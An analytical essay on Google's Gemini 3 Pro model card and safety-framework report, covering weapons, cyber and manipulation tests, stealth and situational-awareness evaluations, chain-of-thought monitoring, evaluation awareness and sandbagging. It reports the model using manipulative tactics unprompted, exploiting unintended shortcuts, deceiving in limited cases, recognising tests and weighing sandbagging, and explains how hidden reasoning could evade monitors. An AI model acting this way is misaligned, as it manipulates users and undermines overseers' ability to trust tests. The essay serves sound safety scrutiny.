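Google says Gemini 3 Pro outperforms its predecessor "across both safety and tone, while keeping unjustified refusals low". The safety claim is generous, because two of the three safety rows got worse and it holds only if the text result gets most of the weight. That weighting may be fair, since the text result is by far the largest change and most people use chatbots mainly through text. Readers can't check whether unjustified refusals are low, because the table gives only the increase, not the level. Some of the gain in text safety may also have come from extra caution, since a model that refuses more often will tend to break fewer rules.

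Readers also cannot combine these numbers with earlier ones to follow Gemini's safety over time. The May card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro and reported a fall of 8.6 points in text violations for the version released that month. Google changed both the prompts and the grading software between the two cards, and it warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in previous cards. The 8.6 points therefore cannot be added to November's 10.4 to show a fall of 19 points over two generations. Changes to prompts and grading can affect results a great deal, as Google's revised image results for Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown in the spring.

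### Human red-teaming and child safety

Specialists from outside the development team also red-teamed the model and found its safety similar to or better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. They looked for a wider range of problems than before, including some that Google's strict policies do not cover, and found "no egregious concerns". The card gives no figures for this work, such as the number of testers, the time they spent or their success rate.

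Google says Gemini 3 Pro met its "launch thresholds" for child safety, which the model had to meet before release. This is more informative than a comparison with an older model, because it means there was a standard the model could have failed. Google does not publish the thresholds or the model's scores, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the standard was.

Google says the two main remaining risks are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safety training, and behaviour that may get worse over a long conversation. It says Gemini 3 Pro resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor but calls them an open research problem. The card contains no measurement of either risk. It lists the same safeguards as the May card, including filtering the training data, further training on human feedback and filters in the finished products.

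### Deep Think and the undated revision

Deep Think is an optional setting in which Gemini 3 Pro uses more computation on a problem and, according to Google, explores several hypotheses in parallel. It raised the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, from 37.5% to 41.0%. Google held Deep Think back at launch for extra safety evaluations and said subscribers to its most expensive plan would get it within weeks.

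The leaked copy of Google DeepMind's card does not mention Deep Think. The copy now on Google's website says that Gemini 3 Pro "now features" it, and that both the content-safety and the severe-risk tests gave results "consistent with" the original ones. Google probably added these sentences after the launch, when it had finished the extra tests. But Google's list of model cards still dates the latest update 18 November 2025, and the card's cover still reads "November, 2025". The May card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had its exact revision date on the cover.

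Google changed other wording too. The leaked card said the model's results on harmful manipulation "did not near" the alert thresholds, while the current one says the model "does not reach" them, which would be true even if the results came close. The body of the FSF report, as Zvi quotes it, has the stronger wording, so the change may be only editorial. Google also removed the word "vetted" from its description of the data it used to teach the model to follow instructions. Without a dated list of changes, readers can find such differences only by comparing the current card with the leaked one.

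"Consistent with" also gives little information about Deep Think's safety. Google published a separate model card for the previous version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, on 1 August 2025, but its list of cards has none for the new version. Treating Deep Think as a setting is reasonable because the underlying model is the same, but the extra computation had mattered before. According to the FSF report, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL itself.

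## What the Frontier Safety Framework report found on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation

Google tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could help people develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate others, and concluded that it had not reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) in any of these areas. The model reached an alert threshold only for cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the weapons alert threshold a few months earlier, and Google had since changed the definition of the weapons CCL.

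### How Google gets from a threat to a decision

Google DeepMind starts with threat modelling, or working out how someone could use a model to cause severe harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, it drew up attack scenarios from published research, case studies, surveys of experts and its own specialists' judgment. It also estimated how much harm each scenario could do. It calls these estimates highly uncertain because historical data is so scarce, and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios matter most.

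Because cyberattacks are common, Google could study them directly. It examined at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, government espionage and attacks on infrastructure. It divided each attack into seven phases, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's goal. One or two experts per case estimated what each phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

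Google distinguishes between harm from the process of manipulation, such as bypassing a person's ability to reason, and harm from its outcome, such as financial loss or damage to democracy. The framework concentrates on outcomes.

Google uses these threat models to choose its early warning tests. Experts review the results and decide whether the model has reached a CCL, leaving a safety margin for the tests' limits. If they cannot rule it out, Google applies safeguards as a precaution, as it did with Deep Think. If they decide the model is below every CCL, the decision to release it follows almost automatically, because under version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) the severe risk from such a model is acceptable for both further development and deployment. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

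Google ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tests on "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. It ran only limited further CBRN tests on the released version because general capability tests showed no material change between the two. The published cyber and manipulation results are for the released version.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

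Version 3 of the framework has one critical capability level (CCL) for CBRN weapons. A model reaches it if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and the result is "additional expected harm at severe scale". The reference scenarios are attacks that Google selected in its threat modelling and has not published. Google also gives no figure for "severe".

Google DeepMind used three kinds of test, starting with multiple-choice questions. It used published biology and chemistry questions, shuffling the answers and asking each question several times to reduce the effect of chance. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory biology, and made a notable gain over Deep Think, the previous best, on one part of it. Its score did not change significantly on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting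 complex virology experiments. Google treats this kind of knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, so a high score doesn't show that a model could help someone carry out an attack, though a low score would be reassuring.

Google also asked the model open-ended questions, some over several turns, about a range of attackers, resources and types of harm. The answers were generally accurate, but they added little to what was already on the web and consistently lacked the detail an attacker with modest resources would need. Where they helped, they mostly saved time. Google reports these results for all the CBRN subjects. Its own testing seems to have become broader since August, when it had no open-ended chemistry questions of its own and relied on outside testers for that subject.

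In the red-teaming, which was the test closest to real use, experts wrote detailed scenarios, divided them into stages and tried to get useful help from the model at each stage. They found minimal uplift over the web in all four domains. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the model again mainly gave faster access to public information, without correct and complete instructions. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable, but they also added little to what was already on the web.

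The experts combined these results with findings from outside testers and a laboratory trial of an earlier Gemini model, and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below both the CCL and the alert threshold.

Google's assessment depends largely on its judgment that saving an attacker time would not add severe harm, but the company did not publish an estimate of that time. It also did not say how many experts took part in the red-teaming or how much they agreed. The multiple-choice scores are the only CBRN results with numbers that outsiders can compare, and Google considers them only indirect evidence.

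### Why Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the weapons alert

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, had said more about the experts' work. Eight internal and seven external experts red-teamed that model on specific scenarios. Google then asked them how much the model would increase a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save the attacker. The experts disagreed about the chance of success without the model, but estimated that it would help substantially more than web searches in some parts of an attack. Google decided that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold mainly because of their assessment and the model's general capabilities.

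By November Google had decided that Deep Think had not reached the CCL itself. It did not say when it finished its analysis, what new evidence it had, or whether it used the old or new definition.

The old CCL described a model that could significantly help a low-resourced actor with scientific procedures that have both peaceful and harmful uses, substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Version 3 replaced the increase in ability with additional expected harm and broadened the definition to include attackers with medium resources. Both versions use a world without generative AI as the baseline.

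Expected harm is the amount of harm an event would cause multiplied by its probability. In a hypothetical example, a model raises a group's chance of carrying out an attack that kills 1,000 people from 1% to 2%. This doubles the group's ability to cause a mass casualty event, however many such groups exist. If ten groups would try in a decade, the model adds 100 expected deaths (ten groups × one percentage point × 1,000 deaths), but if only one would try, it adds ten. The same technical ability can therefore count as more or less dangerous depending on how many people Google expects to attempt an attack and how much damage they would do.

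Google DeepMind says the new framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm" because it no longer focuses mainly on "model capability in isolation". When they announced version 3, Flynn and colleagues said Google had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need its strictest governance and safeguards.

This is a good reason in principle, since the framework exists to prevent severe harm and a model can know a great deal without making an attack more likely. But the new measure is harder for outsiders to check, because it relies on an unpublished estimate of how many people will attempt an attack, which they cannot repeat as they could a test of what a model knows.

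Google may have corrected an alert threshold that overstated the danger, or it may have decided to tolerate more danger before raising an alert. The best way to tell would be to compare one model's results under both frameworks, but Google did not report whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old alert threshold or whether Deep Think would have reached the new one.

Gemini 3 Pro might even have passed under the old rules. Deep Think uses extra computation on each problem, so the standard version of the newer model may have been less useful to an attacker. In support of this explanation, the red-team experts found "substantial" uplift in parts of an attack with Deep Think but only "minimal" uplift with Gemini 3 Pro. However, Google did not say whether the experts and scenarios were the same both times, so those findings may not be comparable. The explanation also fits less well with the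 multiple-choice results, where Gemini 3 Pro matched or beat Deep Think.

A reader would also need the old and new alert thresholds in comparable terms, Google's assumptions about attackers, and a list of any scenarios it had added or dropped. Google said in August that it was withholding its threat models to prevent misuse, which is a sound reason to keep some of this secret. It could still let a trusted outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, compare the two thresholds and publish only its conclusion.

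The timing does not settle the question. Google published version 3 of the framework seven weeks after the Deep Think alert and eight weeks before it released Gemini 3 Pro. So it chose the wording of the new CCL well before the release, but it may already have had early test results, because it tested several versions of the model during development. It has never published the CBRN alert threshold, so nobody outside the company can tell when Google set it.

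The cyber alert stayed on under version 3, and Google kept safeguards against CBRN misuse in place for Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that the rules were not loosened generally. But the change removed a formal step. Google had prepared a safety case for Deep Think, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch, whereas version 3 required no safety case for a model below the CCL.

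In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower "tracked" level for models that create a material risk of CBRN attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". The addition suggests that the new CCL had left out this range of risk. Deep Think may have belonged in it, although Google has not said so. The revision also allows Google to respond to an alert by changing the threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the CCL. Version 3 mentioned changing a threshold only when rapid progress made the safety margin too small.

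Recalibration is a plausible explanation, but Google has not provided the comparison that would let readers check it. That comparison matters because the alert went away after the rules changed, while the models' scores on biology questions were rising.

### Cyberattacks

A model reaches the cyber CCL in version 3 of the framework if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Version 2's criterion of a tenfold cut in costs is gone, but Google still uses its tests to estimate how much a model would save an attacker on average.

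Dividing an attack into phases helps with that estimate because the cost of the phases AI doesn't take over limits the total savings. Suppose an attack costs $1 million and AI takes over phases that account for $600,000 of that, at no cost. The attacker still has to spend $400,000, so the total cost falls by a factor of 2.5. For a tenfold reduction, AI would have to take over phases that account for $900,000.

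Version 2 had a second cyber CCL, for models that could drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations. Google dropped it in version 3 and retired the tests it had used for that CCL. Google DeepMind explains that its older cyber tests add little to its main benchmark. That is plausible for the easier tasks, since Deep Think had solved 73 of the 76 easy ones and all 13 medium ones. But it had solved only three of the 13 hard ones, so running those again could still have shown whether Gemini 3 Pro had improved.

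The main benchmark, which Google had also used for Gemini 2.5 Pro, covers researching a target, developing software tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden. Google and an outside company developed its 50 break-in challenges, and Google concentrated on the 12 hardest. Each one tests a single difficult part of an attack.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, compared with six for Gemini 2.5 models. On two of these, it found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's experts examined the records of those attempts and concluded that the shortcuts had made the tasks only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them as intended. Google counted both as solved, as a precaution. The shortcuts almost certainly made no difference to the alert, because Gemini 3 Pro solved nine without them and Gemini 2.5 models had already met the alert threshold with no more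 than six.

When a model solves 11 of 12 challenges, the test can measure little improvement in later models. Google had expected this and had prepared 13 harder challenges with the same outside company. These cover a wider range of attacks and simulate whole attacks, so the model has to complete several stages in sequence. Gemini 3 Pro did not complete any of the 13 from start to finish. Google treats this preliminary result as confirmation that the model is below the CCL.

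The result is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out attacks like these on its own. It is weaker evidence about uplift, which is the subject of the CCL. A model that completed three of a challenge's four stages would score zero, but it would save a lot of work for a skilled person who could do the fourth. Google says that even partial automation of the key skills could reduce the resources attackers need. Results for each stage would show how close the model came, but Google has said only that it hopes to publish more details.

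### How one success in many attempts counts

The scores also depend on how many times the model tries. Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, even if all the others fail. If a model has a probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose the model has a 2% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt. Its chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so ten attempts give it about an 18% chance of solving the challenge. With 75 attempts, that chance rises to about 78%. If all 12 hard challenges were this difficult for the model, it would solve about two on average with ten attempts each and about nine with 75, even though it was no more capable.

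The table applies the same 2% chance to the number of attempts Google gave each model.

| Model | Attempts per hard challenge | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro | 10–30 | 18–45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 50 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 78% |

In an appendix, Google DeepMind says that Gemini 3 Pro benefited from "increased attempt budgets" compared with earlier generations. It did have more attempts than the 2.0 models and Deep Think, but the November report lists even more for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. The figure for 2.5 Pro, 100 attempts, may be a combined total, because the August card shows that Google tested two variants of that model with 50 attempts each. If so, Gemini 3 Pro had more attempts than either variant alone.

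The number of attempts therefore probably doesn't explain most of the rise from six to 11. Google also gave Gemini 3 Pro tools that the earlier models lacked: web search for every challenge, a tool for reading long files on Linux systems, and Python on Windows systems. Gemini 3 Pro could also take more steps in each attempt than the 40 Google allowed the others. The extra tools and steps may explain some of its improvement, and Google warns that the results are not strictly comparable. Google could have measured the effect of the tools by running Gemini 2.5 Pro again with them.

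The comparison with older models is also uncertain because Google has given different figures for them. In August it reported that Deep Think had solved four of the 12 hard challenges and had improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro overall, but in November it reported that Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. Different numbers of attempts or changes to the challenges could explain the difference.

Google's priorities make sense for an early warning. Real attackers can try repeatedly and give a model whatever tools they like, so cautious testers should do the same. Learning what the newest model can do matters more than keeping conditions the same for older ones. But one success in many attempts shows that a model can do something, not that it can do so reliably. A model that succeeds 2% of the time needs 50 attempts on average, which costs money and, against a real target, increases the risk of detection.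 Readers could better judge how much the model could save an attacker if they had success rates per attempt.

### Manipulation

Google calls the manipulation CCL exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk has only recently begun. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its interactions with people. The change must also be reasonably likely to cause additional expected harm at severe scale.

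Google DeepMind tested how often Gemini 3 Pro tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. To measure how often it tries, Google looked for manipulative tactics in conversations with human volunteers and in simulated ones, where another chatbot played a user with a decision to make. In some simulated conversations, Google told Gemini only to help the user decide. In others, it told Gemini to win the user over to a particular position and described manipulative tactics it could use.

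Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro under both sets of instructions. Google gave no figures, so readers could not tell how large the increase was. The increase is more worrying in the conversations where Gemini only had to help the user, because nobody had asked it to persuade anyone. Google said it saw no evidence that the extra cues made the model better at manipulating people, and it based its verdict mainly on its second test, which measured whether manipulation succeeded.

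For that test, Google recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. In the published results, 421 talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and could use manipulative tactics. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Google measured changes in belief by having everyone rate their opinion before and after, and measured behaviour by asking whether they would sign a petition or donate to a cause related to the topic.

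Google reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people for whom it happened divided by the number for whom it did not. An odds ratio divides the odds in the chatbot group by the odds in the flashcard group, so a ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot worked no better than the flashcards. Zvi quotes two ratios from Google's chart, 3.44 and 3.57, and notes that Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor at getting people to act.

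A ratio of 3.5 can describe very different effects. If 1% of the flashcard readers changed their minds, about 3.4% of the chatbot users did. If 10% of the readers did, 28% of the chatbot users did. Google did not give the underlying percentages, so the November report does not show how many people the model persuaded.

Both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro had significantly more effect than the flashcards on most measures. Google found no statistically significant difference between the two models and said the results were not near the alert thresholds.

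The study was too small to show that the models were equally manipulative. Google's description doesn't make clear whether 421 people talked to each model or 421 were split between the two. If about half the people in each group changed their minds, a rough calculation suggests that a difference between the models would have to be about seven percentage points to be statistically significant with 421 people per model, and about ten if the 421 were split. Smaller improvements in a model's ability to manipulate people could have gone undetected.

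### A larger study of manipulation

Google supplied many of the missing figures four months later in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind (2026) describes the study as part of the foundation for how it tests models such as Gemini 3 Pro. The study consisted of nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two fictitious investment funds or a choice between two fictitious health supplements.

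In each experiment, one group talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a chatbot with the same goal but instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A third group read flashcards that were also one-sided, so the study measured how much more persuasive the model was than selective reading material. A comparison with balanced information might have shown a larger effect.

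The researchers asked for opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a belief as flipped if a person who began on the opposite side crossed the midpoint. They counted it as strengthened if a person who already leaned the intended way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The table shows the results for people who began on the opposite side.

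| Subject | Changed sides after flashcards | Changed sides after a chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 55% |

These effects are substantial for short conversations, although people may give up an opinion about an imaginary investment fund more easily than one they have held for years. Changes in behaviour were smaller. In the policy experiments, 40% of those who talked to the manipulative chatbot were willing to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read flashcards. Donations rose from 12% to 15%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

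Akbulut and colleagues also published how often the model used eight manipulative cues, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt, in the policy experiments. The cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. In simulated conversations the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%, compared with 1.9% when the model only had to help the user decide. The researchers did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the size of the increase that Google reported in November is still unknown. Another AI model counted the cues, and it agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set.

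The study gives some support to Google's view that more cues do not necessarily make manipulation more successful. In the policy experiments, the chatbot with explicit instructions used cues more than three times as often as the other chatbot, but it was not significantly more persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while attacks on an opposing group were associated with more. These are correlations, so the model may have used some tactics more often on people who were already resisting.

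The study also found that the model had much more influence on financial choices than on health choices, and that the results from India differed significantly from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Before the release, Google had published results only for UK participants, and it measured their behaviour with petitions and donations. Its conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the alert threshold may therefore not hold for people elsewhere or for decisions about money. Google has not said how large an effect would trigger the alert, so readers cannot compare even the larger study's results with the threshold.

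## What the report found on AI research, misalignment and safeguards

Google also tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could do AI research and whether it had the abilities needed to undermine human control. It concluded that the model was below the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for both. In the same report, Google assessed how readable the model's written reasoning was, gave examples of the model recognising that it was in a test, and described its safeguards against misuse.

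### The two levels for AI research

Google DeepMind lists four main dangers from AI that is good at AI research. Malicious groups could build dangerous systems more easily. Developers could come to depend on AI assistants that subtly sabotage their work. A large lead in automated research could destabilise relations between countries or concentrate economic power. Progress could become too fast for people and institutions to keep up. Nothing like this has happened before, so Google did not try to quantify the harm. It set the CCLs at the point where its research suggested a need for stronger safeguards.

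A model reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and automating one team would be much easier. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate.

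In version 3 of its framework, Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection against theft for models at the automation level than for models at any other CCL, because a thief with enough computing power could use one to quickly develop far more capable models.

### How Google ran RE-Bench

For both levels Google relied on RE-Bench, the set of AI research problems it had also used for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The full set has seven problems. Google left out two that require internet access and ran the other five as follows:

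1. The model made 24 separate runs at each problem, with a limit of two hours per run.
2. Google repeatedly drew random samples of 16 runs from the 24. Sixteen two-hour runs add up to a budget of 32 hours.
3. It took the best score in each sample and used the spread of those best scores to estimate the uncertainty.
4. It scaled the scores so that 1 equals a solution written by a human expert.

Taking the best score makes sense because someone using the model could keep just its best solution. This only works if the model has access to its scores. It doesn't on one problem, the Scaling Law Experiment, so Google used the average score there.

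Statisticians call this repeated sampling bootstrapping, and it shows how much a result depends on luck. Suppose one run out of 24 was far better than the others. Bootstrapping usually allows the same run to appear more than once in a sample, in which case about half of the samples of 16 would include the exceptional run (1 − (23/24)^16 ≈ 49%). The best score would then vary widely between samples, and the margin of error would be wide.

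Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the Scaling Law Experiment and on Optimize LLM Foundry, where the model has to make a training script run faster. It scored about the same as they did on the other three problems. Google called the overall score "substantially below" the alert threshold.

The model did about as well as the human solutions, though that wording could suggest a weak performance. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card for the next version, gives Gemini 3 Pro's average as 1.04. The newer model averaged 1.27 with its Deep Think setting. On Optimize LLM Foundry, it cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. The newer model still did not reach the threshold. Google has not published the threshold, but it must be above 1.27 unless Google changed it between the two releases.

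### What the scores say about automation and acceleration

Google argues that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of an AI researcher's job, so a model with a low score is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. This is sound as an argument about automation. RE-Bench tests short problems with automatic scoring. To replace a research team, a model would have to solve such problems and also choose questions, run long projects and make sense of unclear results. This is a good reason to set the threshold above human performance, as Google did. But a score of 1.04 is low only relative to that threshold, and Google does not explain how it chose the size of the gap.

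The argument is weaker for acceleration, because a model can speed up researchers without being able to finish a project itself. Suppose a team spends 40% of its time writing and fixing code, and a model halves that time. Each project then takes 80% as long, so the team completes 25% more projects a year.

In version 3 of its framework, Google DeepMind says that it expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into researchers' workflows, and that it may use information about its own progress to judge how close it is to these CCLs. Such information would be much better evidence than a benchmark, since the acceleration CCL concerns how the pace of research has changed. Google published none of it for Gemini 3 Pro. It did not say how much its researchers used the model or whether their projects were getting faster. Instead, it reasoned that a model below the alert threshold for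 automation could not yet substantially accelerate progress.

Google was probably right about Gemini 3 Pro at launch, if only because a new model has had little time to change the pace of a field. For the same reason, no test before release can show whether a model will reach this CCL. Google would have to check again after its staff had used the model for some months.

### Misalignment: testing abilities instead of motives

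A model with harmful aims would have a reason to behave well during a test, so good behaviour is weak evidence that its aims are harmless. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing whether a model could do serious damage if it tried. The paper focuses on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. It argues that a model that fails its tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming.

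The tests cover situational awareness, which is a model's ability to work out and use relevant facts about the setting it is running in, and stealth, which is its ability to get around basic oversight. In the stealth tests, Google gives the model a goal that its overseers would object to and checks whether it can achieve it without raising suspicion. Google DeepMind believes that a model would need basic situational awareness, and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions.

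The framework has two CCLs for these abilities, which it groups under "instrumental reasoning", or working out the steps towards a goal. A model reaches level 1 if it is aware and stealthy enough that, without extra safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. It reaches level 2 if Google cannot rule this out even when monitoring what the model writes, including its reasoning.

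Gemini 3 Pro solved three of 11 situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, and Google concluded that the model had reached neither level. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved two of 11 situational awareness tests and two of five stealth tests. Gemini 3 Pro made notable gains on two of the awareness tests but did much worse than its predecessors on one of the stealth tests.

When describing its risk modelling, Google says it used the five stealth tests that Phuong and colleagues had introduced, but when describing its method it says there were four, and it reports results for four. It does not say which test it left out or why. The change makes it harder to compare the two models' totals.

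As with the main CBRN tests, Google ran these tests on a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and expected the final version to do about as well. Google had no rule for what to do if the model had passed. Version 3 describes the misalignment CCLs as exploratory and "for illustration only", and does not set criteria for acceptable risk for them, as it does for the other CCLs. Google considers its AI research tests the more mature check on misalignment.

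The results still affected how Google judged other evidence. When outside testers found that the model was prone to deception in certain limited circumstances, Google judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. This reasoning holds only while models keep failing the tests. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its other results were uneven, and Google DeepMind still judged it to be below the alert threshold.

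Two months later, in version 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind replaced the exploratory CCLs with a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, which, unlike them, has rules for accepting risk. Google can release a model that reaches this level if safeguards reduce the risk enough, or if it judges the model very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies that would make these abilities dangerous. The second route depends on evidence about how a model tends to behave, which the ability tests were designed to make unnecessary.

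### Reading the model's chain of thought

Gemini 3 Pro writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, explains why this text can help with safety. A model of this type passes information through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a token, so to carry out a longer series of steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Some of its reasoning on hard tasks must therefore appear in the text, which people can usually understand because the model learned from human writing. A second AI system can then read the text and flag a plan to cheat or deceive.

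Google's framework suggests this kind of monitoring as a safeguard for models at instrumental reasoning level 1. It would be of little use if the chain of thought became unreadable, so Google checked some examples by hand and used two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer. An AI model scores each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on both. Emmons and colleagues apply the measures only to difficult problems that the model answered correctly, because on easy problems the text may have little to do with how the model found the answer.

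They checked the scoring by spoiling good examples. The legibility scores fell to half the maximum or less when they encoded the text or replaced words with nonsense, and the coverage scores fell when they removed important steps.

Google DeepMind reports that 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output, with no drop from the previous generation. Emmons and colleagues had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.81% for legibility and 99.38% for coverage, but those were average scores as a percentage of the maximum, while Google describes the new figures as shares of transcripts. If every transcript scored 3 out of 4 for legibility, for example, the average would be 75%, but Google could still count all of them as comprehensible. Google does not say what score a transcript needed to count or how many transcripts it examined.

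### What Google rewarded in training

Google disclosed how it had trained Gemini 3 Pro's chain of thought because a model punished for suspicious-looking thoughts may keep misbehaving but stop writing about it. Google first had the model imitate examples written by other reasoning models, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It penalised long chains of thought to make the reasoning more efficient but, with "some minor exceptions", calculated the other rewards without looking at the thoughts.

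This approach is cautious, but it does not remove the problem. Korbak and colleagues warn that penalizing length could lead a model to leave out important steps, and point out that rewarding pleasant final answers can indirectly change the thoughts, since the same network produces both. Google's disclosure is useful because outsiders could not have learned this by using the model, but it does not describe the exceptions, so readers cannot judge whether they were minor.

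A perfectly legible chain of thought may still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might recognise a question from its training data, recall the answer, and then write out a correct derivation that it had not used. A reader could follow every step to the same answer, so the text would get full marks for legibility and coverage. Emmons and colleagues say that they are not measuring faithfulness, which nobody can observe directly, and that their measures do not replace tests on models that are trying to hide something.

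Google nevertheless concludes that, when a task cannot be solved without reasoning, the model's written thoughts accurately show how it reasoned. It bases this on its training method, the readability of the text, and the argument that a model has to write down its reasoning to solve hard tasks. These are reasonable grounds for expecting much of the reasoning on hard tasks to be visible, but they do not show that all of it is. Korbak and colleagues note that a model could write down only harmless-looking reasoning and hide the incriminating part, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. The one complete example that Google printed is not a demanding test, because the model only had to count how many of five animals are better at swimming than flying.

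### Signs that the model recognised tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Google's staff looked for it by reading transcripts from the AI research and misalignment tests. Google DeepMind reports "a number of" cases in which Gemini 3 Pro clearly recognised that it was an AI model in an artificial environment. In one, the model wrote that its task was probably a test of whether it could change its own constraints. In another, it noticed an email with an impossible time stamp, attributed this to a flaw in the simulation, and carried on without mentioning it.

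Google also searched text the model produced late in its training and found at least one example of evaluation awareness. When a situation seemed contradictory or impossible, the model sometimes expressed frustration, and occasionally suggested that its surroundings might not be real. In one case it wrote "My trust in reality is fading" and added an emoticon of a figure flipping over a table. Because the model learned from a great deal of human writing about frustration, the line doesn't show that it has feelings, but it does show that some training exercises were unrealistic enough for the model to comment on them. Google warns that a model aware of oversight during training may be more likely to underperform on purpose later.

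This deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would undermine Google's conclusions about what the model cannot do. Google ran automated checks for it in every risk area and found no examples. Staff also spot-checked transcripts for ordinary problems that could lower a score, such as faulty tools and error messages. In one stealth test, the model considered whether to "sandbag" by giving up its secret goal because it was close to being caught, but it decided to continue. It seems to have been weighing tactics within the exercise, not hiding its abilities from Google.

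This evidence is partly circular. Checking a model's written reasoning for sandbagging works only if the model writes down its intention to sandbag. Google has reason to think Gemini 3 Pro could not conceal such a plan, because it did badly on the stealth tests, but sandbagging would distort those results too. One stealth score fell, which is a little odd for a model that improved at so much else, though chance or a different approach to the task could explain it.

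The cyber results are more reassuring, because a model hiding dangerous abilities in general would probably not have set off the cyber alert. Google could strengthen the case with a check that does not rely on the chain of thought, such as training a copy of the model on similar tasks to see whether its scores jump.

### How awareness affects tests of behaviour

Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for tests of what a model tends to do, such as how often it manipulates people or deceives a user. A model can try its hardest on every task and still behave differently when it recognises a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that suppressing evaluation awareness made models take harmful covert actions more often, and adding it made them take such actions less often. If Gemini 3 Pro reacted the same way, tests would make it look safer than it is.

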